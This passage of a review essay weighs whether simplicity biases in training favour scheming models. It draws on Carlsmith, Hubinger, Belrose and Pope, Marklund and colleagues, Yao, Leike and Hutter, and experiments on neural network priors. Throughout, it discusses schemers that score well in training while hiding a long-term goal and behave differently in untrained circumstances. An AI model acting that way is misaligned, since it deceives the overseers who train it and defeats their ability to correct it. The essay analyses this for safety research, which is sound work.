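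We can picture the goal as a pointer to a position in a numbered list of concepts. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, the intended goal is at position 12,634, and the first 100 positions include some goals that would suit a schemer. Specifying a position takes roughly its base-2 logarithm in bits, so a goal at position 100 would take about 7 fewer bits than the intended goal. For his second estimate, he supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits for an average concept. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

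Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why SGD favours simplicity. If it does so because simplicity frees parameters for other uses, freeing 50 in a trillion is negligible. But a Bayesian learner with a program-length prior compares absolute lengths, so 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵, however large the network is. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD picks models with probabilities like these. If SGD did, even his small estimates would favour schemers very strongly, but otherwise the simplicity argument may give almost no reason to expect them.

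He raises several other doubts. The intended goal may itself be short, such as collecting gold coins in a game. Hubinger and others have suggested that minimising the error in predicting the next token is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. And if SGD favours simple functions because real-world patterns tend to be simple, that reason applies to a model's predictions but not to its goals.

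The argument also has an odd consequence. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, and SGD selected strongly for simple goals whatever the path of training, SGD would produce models with that goal even if their training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Goals prominent in training may instead be easier to point to, but the intended goal and the reward are especially prominent, so this would help honest models as well.

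A model may also scheme to stop training from changing its goal, but it has less reason to do so if SGD keeps simplifying the goal even while the model scores well, because scheming then won't protect the goal. Overall, Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

### The whole program has to be short

In Hubinger's formula, only the goal varies, but a program-length prior penalises the length of the whole program. A schemer has to work out what its trainers reward, see why it should comply for now, and decide when to stop. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning may take extra parameters. A forum commenter on Hubinger's argument objected that a schemer's world-model must contain a full specification of the training objective, along with a pointer to it. The schemer also needs a goal of its own, while an honest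 model can use that pointer as its goal.

Defenders can reply that the schemer doesn't need to store these conclusions, because a general planner with a long-term goal and a good world-model will work out that scoring well is useful. This takes more computation but not necessarily more code. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's argument, describes schemers as simpler but slower than honest models. It adds that pushing models to use less computation is unlikely to be a practical remedy, because the models would perform worse.

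K does not depend on running time, so the reply works for a program-length prior. It is less convincing for a network with limited time to produce each output. Such a network may have to store some conclusions instead of deriving them again each time, and storage takes parameters. An honest model that plans well could also work out the details from a short goal, such as "Do what this training process rewards", although what training rewards may differ from what the developers intended.

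Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about this when they discussed the pessimistic imitator. Nobody has measured how long either kind of model would be. When two programs share nearly all their code, either one could easily be the shorter.

### Specifying a safe outcome in advance

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study designers who must write a reward function before the agent starts work. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. The designers' true reward is r\*, but the agent maximises a proxy, r̂. The agent is capable enough to know its environment perfectly.

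They use the mutual information I(r\*; r̂) to measure how many bits the proxy reveals, on average, about the true reward. This quantity depends on a probability distribution over the rewards that the designers might have, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single object. But it also sets a minimum length. If the agent builds its proxy from a message of fixed length, the message must have at least I(r\*; r̂) bits.

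Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a policy chosen without knowledge to a reward function chosen without knowledge. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, which is useless but fairly harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will rearrange the world arbitrarily, which is probably much worse. Let V̄ be the average true reward from maximising the best reward function that someone could choose without knowing the designers' preferences or the environment, and let σ̄ be the standard deviation. In the cases that concern Marklund and colleagues, both are close to zero. The safety threshold V† is well above both, but no higher than what the best uninformed policy achieves.

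Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here KL is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are independent of what the environment makes achievable.

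A simplified case shows why the bound holds. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe. We divide the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, and the environment makes just one group achievable. The designers don't know which, so their proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in many groups. With no information, the top outcome in a group is safe 1% of the time. To make it safe half the time, the proxy needs at least 2.3 bits of information about that group, which is the KL divergence between a 50% coin and a 1% coin. Since the groups' rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is at least about 2,300 bits.

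Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was impossible. But the KL term measures the bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, not to write one out in full. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at one in a million, this term is only 9 bits. A billion alternatives would then take about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte, which is still a lot to ask of designers but far less than billions of terabytes.

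For the KL term to reach a terabyte with the same V†, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be around 1 in 2^(16 trillion). This might happen if almost every conceivable record of the future is meaningless noise, but then a short rule could exclude the noise, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists. In effect, the theorem assumes that human preferences have no pattern a short program could capture.

Their Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, while rewards in different cells are independent. The probability p becomes the chance of reaching the most achievable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not lower the bound much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. At one extreme, a whole cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. At the other, if a cell contains a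 billion outcomes and each is independently achievable with probability one in a billion, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the bound shrinks from billions of bits to a handful.

The argument also depends on the assumption that preferences are independent of the environment. People are part of the world, and their books, laws and conversations record a great deal about what they want. A system that learns about the world learns about them too, and could perhaps locate their preferences with a short pointer, as in Carlsmith's picture. If so, designers would have to supply only the bits that the system couldn't learn from the world. The work on planners and rewards suggests that they would still have to supply some, since even complete knowledge of human behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

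Marklund and colleagues say that their result concerns a reward fixed in advance. They suggest instead letting the agent ask questions, receive feedback and learn what its designers want as it works. The theorem also doesn't cover systems trained to imitate human actions. They leave open whether the theorem applies to a trained model that no longer learns and may not be maximising anything.

They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if designers limit the agent's capability with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies can turn out better than others, an agent with a suitable penalty and proxy outperforms them on average. But a base policy that imitates people is not uninformed, and if it is a Bayes mixture, the failure Cohen and colleagues describe can still occur.

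### Rarity among all policies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a much more sweeping conclusion, that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. One of its theorems states that the shortest description of a truly safe policy is longer than any feasible network could store, because safety depends on a huge number of independent and arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos.

The proof sketch doesn't include a count of these rules. A million pages of rules, for example, with 3,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character, would take 24 billion bits before compression. That is 2.4% of the capacity of a trillion-parameter network that stores one bit per parameter. A system could also look rules up instead of memorising them. The true number of rules may be much larger, but Chaitin's 1974 result implies that no fixed proof system can prove a very large lower bound on K for any particular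 function that we can write out, so the case for such a bound has to rest on evidence about the rules themselves.

Another of Yao's theorems is that safe policies are extremely rare. If a policy gives a yes-or-no answer to every input of m bits, there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. If only one of them is safe, that is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸ for m = 10.

Rarity in this sense is unrelated to description length. In Yao's example, the single safe policy outputs 0 for every input. Its program is among the shortest in any ordinary language, so a program-length prior would give it one of the highest weights of any policy. Every other policy is also 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so the figure doesn't distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones, or policies that are easy to specify from those that are hard.

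The rarity of the wanted policy is also weak evidence about what training will find. An input of 10 bits has 1,024 possible values. Each labelled value halves the number of policies that fit the data, so labelling all 1,024 leaves exactly one policy. A learner with a suitable prior may need far fewer examples. The correct answer to almost any learning problem is just as rare among all possible functions, and learning algorithms often find it.

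Yao also claims that the policies that are safe by some margin ε have measure zero in the space of a network's parameters, so a random choice of parameters would practically never produce one. The proof relies on a network's safety margin changing continuously with its parameters. But then, if some network has a margin strictly greater than ε, all networks with close enough parameters are also safe by that margin. Those parameters fill a region with positive volume, which contradicts the claim. Yao wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small step can always bring the margin below ε. Yao's results about training paths and learning from data also depend on safe policies being this rare, so they don't provide independent support.

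In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%, or about one in 270) were safe, meaning that their hazard probability was below the 1% threshold. Finding a safe policy therefore took only about 8 bits of selection. Real systems are far more complicated, and the share of safe policies may be much smaller. But training doesn't choose policies at random, and doing so would be useless anyway because competent policies are also rare.

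Nobody can label every possible input to a language model, so many safe and unsafe policies will fit any set of training data. The policy that training produces depends on how training generalises to new inputs, and we can't determine that by counting policies.

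## The case that description length says little about what training produces

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that we can't determine whether training will produce a schemer by counting possible networks. They also doubt that description length is relevant to neural networks. Hubinger's reply relies on the program-length prior, so we have to ask whether networks have such a prior and which programming language should define it.

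### A parallel argument that networks must overfit

A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope construct an argument for overfitting that parallels the strict counting argument for scheming. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are far more ways to overfit, so by this argument training should produce a network that overfits.

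Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of these functions give the right sum for all of them. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of those also gets at least half of the other problems right. If training picked a function at random from those that fit, we would never see a network generalise, but networks trained on this task do.

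The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that, with suitable training settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while rewarding errors on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks do no better than chance on new data, and many have parameters close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while nearby networks with near-perfect training scores stayed below 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

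Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about SGD would have been right to take overfitting seriously. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, it is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. The same kind of guess about his leisure would have been wrong, but that tells us little about his taste in food. To conclude that SGD avoids schemers, we would need to know what it favours about networks that generalise, and whether schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but that brings us back to the original dispute.

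Carlsmith is right that one failed count doesn't show that SGD avoids schemers. But this count was wrong by a much wider margin than any guess about Bob could be. If the number of functions affected training much, odds of 10^185,000,000 to 1 would have outweighed every other factor. So anyone who wants to count schemers has to count something other than functions.

### The principle of indifference

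Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half of the cubes have sides under 50 centimetres if all lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely. Similarly, schemers may outnumber honest models by a trillion to one if we count goals one by one, but the odds are even if we count only two outcomes, scheming and not scheming.

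One way to rescue the principle is to apply it only to whatever explains everything else, an idea Belrose and Pope take from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If a network's goal explains its behaviour, we could treat all goals as equally likely without doing the same for functions, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

Belrose and Pope answer that a network need not have a separate slot for its goal, and that a goal may be only a convenient summary of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system contains a simple objective, but with more plans to choose from, it would be more likely to pick one that the classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever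 and never operating, than a cunning plan to prevent lawsuits.

This example also matters for Hubinger's formula, in which the goal has its own length. If the network has no part that corresponds to the goal, or has one that doesn't control the system's behaviour, we may learn little about that behaviour from the goal's length.

Carlsmith defends a more ordinary view of goals. People buy a flight to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will take them. If a model plans in the same way, it has goals in a fairly demanding sense, and his report covers only models that pursue goals. He also asks what should replace the principle of indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most of us would give any particular resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

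In the town example, people are the natural unit to count, but nobody has proposed a comparable unit for goals. With a program-length prior, bits could serve as that unit, but only if the length of a goal's description is related to how likely training is to produce that goal.

### Whether "simple" means more than "likely"

We could call a hypothesis simple if it has a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. Belrose and Pope point out that "simple" in this sense just means "likely", so we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to predict which networks training will produce. If "simple" means something else, someone has to show that SGD favours hypotheses that are simple in that other sense.

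Two of Hubinger's comments on the essay illustrate the difference. He suggests that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity because they can run algorithms that need more computation, so speed matters less in choosing between algorithms. This claim about networks could turn out to be false. He also argues that if Occam's razor is right, a learning method generalises exactly as well as it approximates a simplicity prior, so larger networks, which generalise better, must approximate one better. This in effect makes a "simplicity prior" whatever leads to good generalisation, so we can't use it to work out whether schemers are simple.

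Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the simplicity argument. An overfitting network could follow a very simple rule outside its training set, such as always answering 0, while a network that generalises has to keep doing something complicated. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, and SGD should tend to produce it. Carlsmith objects that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a very different function.

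Program length supports Carlsmith here. A program that answers 0 for every pair outside the training set has to recognise the 992 pairs inside it, and specifying an arbitrary set of 992 pairs out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. A program that adds every pair correctly needs no such list and might take a few hundred bits. The parody therefore fails if "simple" means "has a short program in an ordinary language". This definition does not depend on what training produces, so we can ask whether training is likely to produce networks that meet it.

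### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger argues that counting arguments work if we weight possibilities by program length. Suppose one program fits the data with a general rule and takes n bits. To memorise the data instead takes 2n bits, followed by m bits that determine what to do with new inputs. There are 2^m ways to fill in those last bits, so there are 2^m memorising programs of 2n + m bits each. Their total weight is

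2^m × 2^-(2n+m) = 2^-2n.

Having more memorising programs doesn't increase their total weight, because each bit that doubles their number also halves the weight of each one. The general rule has weight 2^-n, which is 2^n times the total weight of the memorising programs.

We can do a similar calculation for the addition problem if we assume the 992 training problems were a random sample. A program that is wrong on at least half of all pairs has a chance of at most 2^-992 of answering every training problem correctly. The prior weights of all such programs sum to at most 1, so the ones that fit the training data have a total weight of at most 2^-992 on average. If correct addition takes 300 bits, it has a weight of at least 2^-300, so the bad programs that fit have, on average, at most 2^-692 times the weight of correct addition. A learner with a program-length prior would almost certainly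 generalise.

The same calculation doesn't rule out schemers. It removes programs that often err on the kind of problem seen in training, but a successful schemer answers those problems correctly and changes its behaviour only in circumstances that training never included. Like the hypothesis that the clerk will refuse requests in French, the schemer keeps its weight until those circumstances arise.

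To compare schemers with honest models, Hubinger assumes that both use the same world-model and planning procedure. Let a be the number of bits in the shortest goal that makes a model honest. A schemer needs l bits to specify that it has some long-term goal, and b more bits to say which one. If all 2^b choices work, the schemers' total weight, leaving out the parts that all the models share, is

2^b × 2^-(l+b) = 2^-l.

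The honest goal has weight 2^-a, so schemers are more likely whenever l is less than a. This can be true even if the honest goal is shorter than every individual schemer's goal (a < l + b). In the earlier example of a trillion schemers, l is 10, b is 40 and a is 20. Hubinger goes further and thinks a is probably greater than l + b, so even a single schemer's goal can be shorter than the honest one.

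The calculation assumes that every way of filling in the b bits produces a goal that leads to scheming. If only one in a thousand does, we have to add 10 bits to l. A commenter also pointed out that Hubinger allows for only one non-scheming goal. A model's world-model may contain many quantities that closely track reward, and the model could score just as well by pursuing any of them. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions would complicate the analysis.

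Nobody has estimated a or l for a real network. Hubinger compares the formal argument to a proof-checker, which can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. His reply does show that networks could generalise well and still be likely to scheme, so the failure of the overfitting argument does not by itself refute the argument about scheming.

### Whether networks have such a prior

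Belrose replied that there is no reason to expect conclusions about Turing machines, the idealised computers behind K, to apply to neural networks. SGD adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time developers have already fixed, and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Belrose might accept that a learner with Solomonoff's prior would be prone to scheming, but sees this as a reason not to model deep learning with that prior. In another discussion, Belrose said it would be shocking if the kind of simplicity that networks are biased towards had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

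Hubinger conceded that Kolmogorov complexity gets some things about networks badly wrong. He uses it as a first approximation because it at least predicts that learners generalise, and he thinks any replacement should also predict this. Another commenter thought the formulas made matters worse because they make guesses look rigorous, such as the guess that a network divides into a world-model, a planner and a goal.

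The two sides are closer than this suggests. One commenter said a draft of the essay had described the overfitting argument's mistake as counting functions instead of parameter settings. Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. Hubinger agreed with this diagnosis and said his own arguments were about parameter settings, but that researchers don't understand these well enough to count them effectively. Belrose said the correct calculation would use the probability distribution from which developers actually draw a network's initial parameters, but wouldn't call that a counting argument.

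So both would accept evidence about how much of a real network's parameter space produces each kind of behaviour. Description length is useful if it predicts these proportions, but no proof about programs can show that it does. The theorem on KL limits has the same gap. Cohen and colleagues write that results from algorithmic information theory may not apply in practice, so they tested a language model.

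### A language that favours any behaviour

Even if a learner uses a program-length prior, someone has to choose the programming language. For any behaviour a program can produce, we can build a language that gives that behaviour a one-bit code. We take an existing prefix-free language, add a 0 to the front of every program, and make the program "1" produce the chosen behaviour. The new language is still prefix-free, and it can express everything the old one could, using programs one bit longer.

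Suppose we give the one-bit code to H₂, the hypothesis that the clerk will approve everything until the first request in French and then refuse. H₁, which says that the clerk approves everything, now takes 11 bits. The odds shift from 8 to 1 in favour of H₁ to 1,024 to 1 in favour of H₂. After any number of approved English requests, the mixture will assign a 99.9% probability to the clerk refusing the first one in French.

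This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem. An interpreter for the new language, written in the old one, has to contain a program for H₂, so the constant in the theorem grows with the complexity of the favoured behaviour.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such choices can ruin AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent. Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any policy π that a program can compute. They construct an environment ν that behaves just as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays zero reward forever once it does anything else. They then define a new mixture,

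ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no evidence can reduce the weight of ν relative to ξ. The agent thinks that departing from π would bring zero reward with probability 1/(1 + ε), so a departure can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it would keep to a policy that earns 2% of the maximum reward, even if another policy would earn nearly all of it.

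In a task that gives a reward for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a language that makes every policy look equally good. Each program begins with a string that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Since all such strings are equally likely, the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

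Prediction is less sensitive to the choice of language. For any deterministic sequence that a program can generate, the number of errors that Solomonoff induction makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, contrasts this with AIXI, for which there can be no invariance theorem. A predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, whereas an agent that always follows π never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

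Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more, but this can be dangerous because some mistakes are permanent. The Golden Handcuffs agent instead relies on trusted mentors to explore. It may start out strongly biased against a mentor's policy, but it regularly sees what happens when the mentor acts, so it is guaranteed to eventually match the best mentor, whichever universal language is used.

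### Which guarantees survive a change of language

Most people would say that such languages are contrived and that the constants are modest for ordinary languages. We might require that the chosen language and an ordinary language each have a short interpreter written in the other. Leike and Hutter answer that we would still have to choose the ordinary language. Müller (2010), whom they mention, tried to avoid this choice by weighting languages according to how easily they simulate one another, but the attempt failed because no stable set of weights exists.

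Requiring short interpreters wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior, either. With ε = 0.01, programs from the original language need at most 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Programs from the dogmatic language can run in the original one with at most the extra bits needed to describe the original language, π and ε, plus a constant. If π is "do nothing", its description is very short. The requirement therefore rules out dogmas about complicated policies, but may allow dogmas about simple policies.

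Still, nobody has to choose a dogmatic prior, and the constants between ordinary languages may be fairly small. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d in their theorem on KL limits small, since it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. If this code took 50 lines of 40 characters each, or 16,000 bits uncompressed, the total in the earlier example would rise from 360 bits to about 16,300, or 11,300 nats. That is only about 0.01 nats per step over a million steps, but it is far more than the 10 or 20 nats they allowed in their experiment.

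Whether a constant counts as small also depends on where it appears in a theorem. The table shows how each bound changes if switching languages makes the relevant descriptions 10 or 100 bits longer.

| Bound | 10 more bits | 100 more bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total prediction error of ξ | adds 7 nats | adds 69 nats |
| KL divergence needed to switch to a simple policy | adds 7 nats | adds 69 nats |
| Pessimistic imitator's queries (sum of θ³) | multiplies by 10¹² | multiplies by 10¹²⁰ |
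| Failure probability of the 2020 pessimistic agent, for a fixed β | multiplies by about 1,000 | multiplies by 10³⁰ |
| Golden Handcuffs agent's safety handovers, for protection against the same event | multiplies by about 1,000 | multiplies by 10³⁰ |

The bound on prediction error and the theorem on KL limits still hold, because the extra bits only add to the bounds and the totals don't grow with the number of steps. The result that fairly simple new events keep occurring also holds, because adding a constant doesn't change how slowly a quantity grows.

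The guarantees for cautious agents hold in any universal language, but a 100-bit change in description length makes them useless in practice. Designers could keep the 2020 agent's failure probability the same by moving β closer to 1, but this would make the agent more cautious. The Golden Handcuffs agent would need an L about 10³⁰ times larger to cover the same event. If L stays at 2⁴⁰, a 40-bit change could leave no events covered. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that there are no clear criteria for choosing a language.

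The choice of language matters most when comparing two particular goals. Carlsmith's estimates of what a schemer might save include 7 bits and 50 bits, and Hubinger's argument depends on whether l is less than a. Changing the language could easily change the length of each description by more than the difference between them, so the answer could differ between two equally reasonable languages. This is a serious weakness in the simplicity argument for scheming. The theorem on KL limits avoids it because it requires only an upper limit on the length of certain programs, not a comparison of two programs' lengths.

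### Every learner has some simplicity bias

Sterkenburg raises a more basic problem. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability p has a description of about log₂(1/p) bits, so every learner that assigns probabilities favours outcomes with short descriptions in some code. Even a learner that is almost certain the clerk will refuse French requests has a simplicity bias relative to the language in which that hypothesis takes one bit. Saying that a network has a simplicity bias therefore explains nothing about its behaviour unless we specify the code.

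Sterkenburg also explains why the invariance theorem is less reassuring than it seems. If we fix two languages and then study longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix a sequence and then choose the languages, its complexities can differ by any amount. Asking whether a particular goal is simple is like fixing the sequence first.

A similar point applies to the idea that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction, which Ebtekar and Cohen hope might make their agent practical. Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation if we are free to choose the language. We can define a universal language in which the method itself is the only program that finishes within the time limit. He also cites an argument by Neth (2023) that, for practical systems, we can't rely on more data to make the choice of language irrelevant,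 because two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, even when a program generates the data.

He also doubts that the success of Solomonoff induction supports Occam's razor. The method is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and it would still be reliable if the weights had nothing to do with simplicity.

These objections are much weaker if researchers choose a code before they look at a network. For example, they could test whether networks favour functions whose outputs a standard file-compression program compresses well. The test could fail, so a positive result would be informative. Sterkenburg accepts that such a result may be significant but considers it only a starting point, because we would still need to know when the bias helps and when it misleads. To apply the KL theorem to real systems, we would also need to know how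 much probability a trained network assigns to behaviour that matches its data until something new happens and then follows a simple rule.

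## Whether neural networks favour short programs

The claim that training behaves like a program-length prior has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that small networks favour functions that look simple. A stronger one is that their preference falls off with program length, roughly as 2^-K. The strongest is that such a preference would determine which of two goals or policies a large language model learns. Researchers have good evidence about small networks, mixed evidence about program length and almost none about goals.

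### What random networks compute

Training starts from random parameters, so we can ask which functions a network computes before it has seen any data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. We can write each function as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. The researchers set the parameters of a network with 10 layers of 40 units at random 100 million times, and recorded which function it computed each time.

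Since K is uncomputable, they used a stand-in, K̃, from the Lempel-Ziv family of compression methods, which shorten a string by reusing stretches that have already occurred in it. The probability of drawing a function f had an upper limit that fell exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. Complex functions are therefore always rare, although a simple function may be rare too.

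The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability P(f) of each function fell with K at a rate that almost exactly offset this growth, so a random network was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Hubinger's reply about memorising programs relies on the same cancellation. If the bias were slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those with complexity 20.

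Mingard and colleagues could test this because one kind of network, with tanh activations, loses much of its bias when the initial weights are larger. They estimate that when the weights had a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more probable. They trained each version from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got every answer right, then tested it on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias made far more errors when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

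This is good evidence that a bias towards simple functions helps small networks generalise, because changing the bias changed the result. Networks trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern, but there Mingard and colleagues used a different proxy for complexity, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between a network's answers are packed. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

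The experiment is weaker evidence about program length, because Lempel-Ziv compression misses many patterns that a program can exploit. For example, it rates a long run of the binary digits of pi as about as complex as a random string, although a short program prints them. The functions are also defined on only 128 inputs, so switching programming languages could change K by as much as the whole range of complexities in the experiment. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, so the networks favour functions that are simple by several measures, but this doesn't show that they favour low K in particular. Sterkenburg holds that every learner has a simplicity bias in some code, and objects to treating the result as a step towards Solomonoff induction.

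### Why wide networks behave like narrow ones

Redundancy among parameters may be one source of the bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions a narrow network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter space.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, one layer of 1,000 units and one output, and each weight takes one of eight values, including zero. It has 101,000 weights, which take 303,000 bits to specify. The network can compute a function that needs only 10 units if those units' 1,010 weights have the right values and the other 990 units' output weights are zero. The remaining 99,000 weights can have any values, because they feed units that are cut off from the output. Since only 2,000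 weights matter, a random draw of the weights computes this function with a probability of at least 2^-6,000. A function that needs all 1,000 units, each with exact weights, has a probability of only about 2^-294,000, even counting the ways to reorder the units.

The probability thus falls with the number of bits that matter, much as it does under a program-length prior. But those bits describe a narrow network, which Ebtekar and colleagues point out is not quite the same as a short program. A program can repeat a step a million times with a few extra characters, whereas a network without loops needs separate layers for steps that depend on one another. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods.

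### Whether gradient descent adds a bias of its own

Developers train networks with gradient descent, which could favour different functions from those found by drawing parameters at random until a network fits the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines the probability that an optimiser ends at a function f, given the training data and a random start. This probability depends on how many starting points lead to f. If it matched the share of networks computing f among randomly drawn networks that fit the data, the architecture would explain the bias, and the optimiser would only have to find a network that fits. Mingard and colleagues found that the two agree closely in their Boolean experiments.

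The related *volume hypothesis* is that networks generalise because good solutions fill much more of the parameter space than bad ones that fit the training data equally well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two findings that had seemed contradictory. Peleg and Hein found that randomly drawn networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD, while Yang and colleagues found that typical networks that fit the training data often did as well or better. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because finding a fitting network by chance takes too long with more, and Yang and colleagues used far more data.

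Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, with networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, which comes from physics, is a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of accuracies it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones. The table gives the accuracy of their basic network on new images. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks that get every training image right.

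| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the architecture by itself accounts for much of the generalisation. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as data grows. This is true in percentage points, but less clear from the ratio of error rates. With 600 digits, random networks made 2.2 times as many errors as gradient descent (25% against 11.5%), up from 1.7 times with 30. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It also fell for digits when the networks learned from small batches of images, as in SGD.

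The theoretical results are mixed too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. So even if we knew how much parameter space each goal occupied, we might still need to know how the optimiser changes each goal's probability.

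### Small weights and short programs

A theorem by Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects K to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's weights slightly after each training step. It covers transformers (the type of network behind most language models) under two assumptions. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum, and the network applies the same block of layers over and over, with working memory that grows at each pass. Such a network can run any program. For any function f that a program computes on all inputs, the theorem states that

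min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

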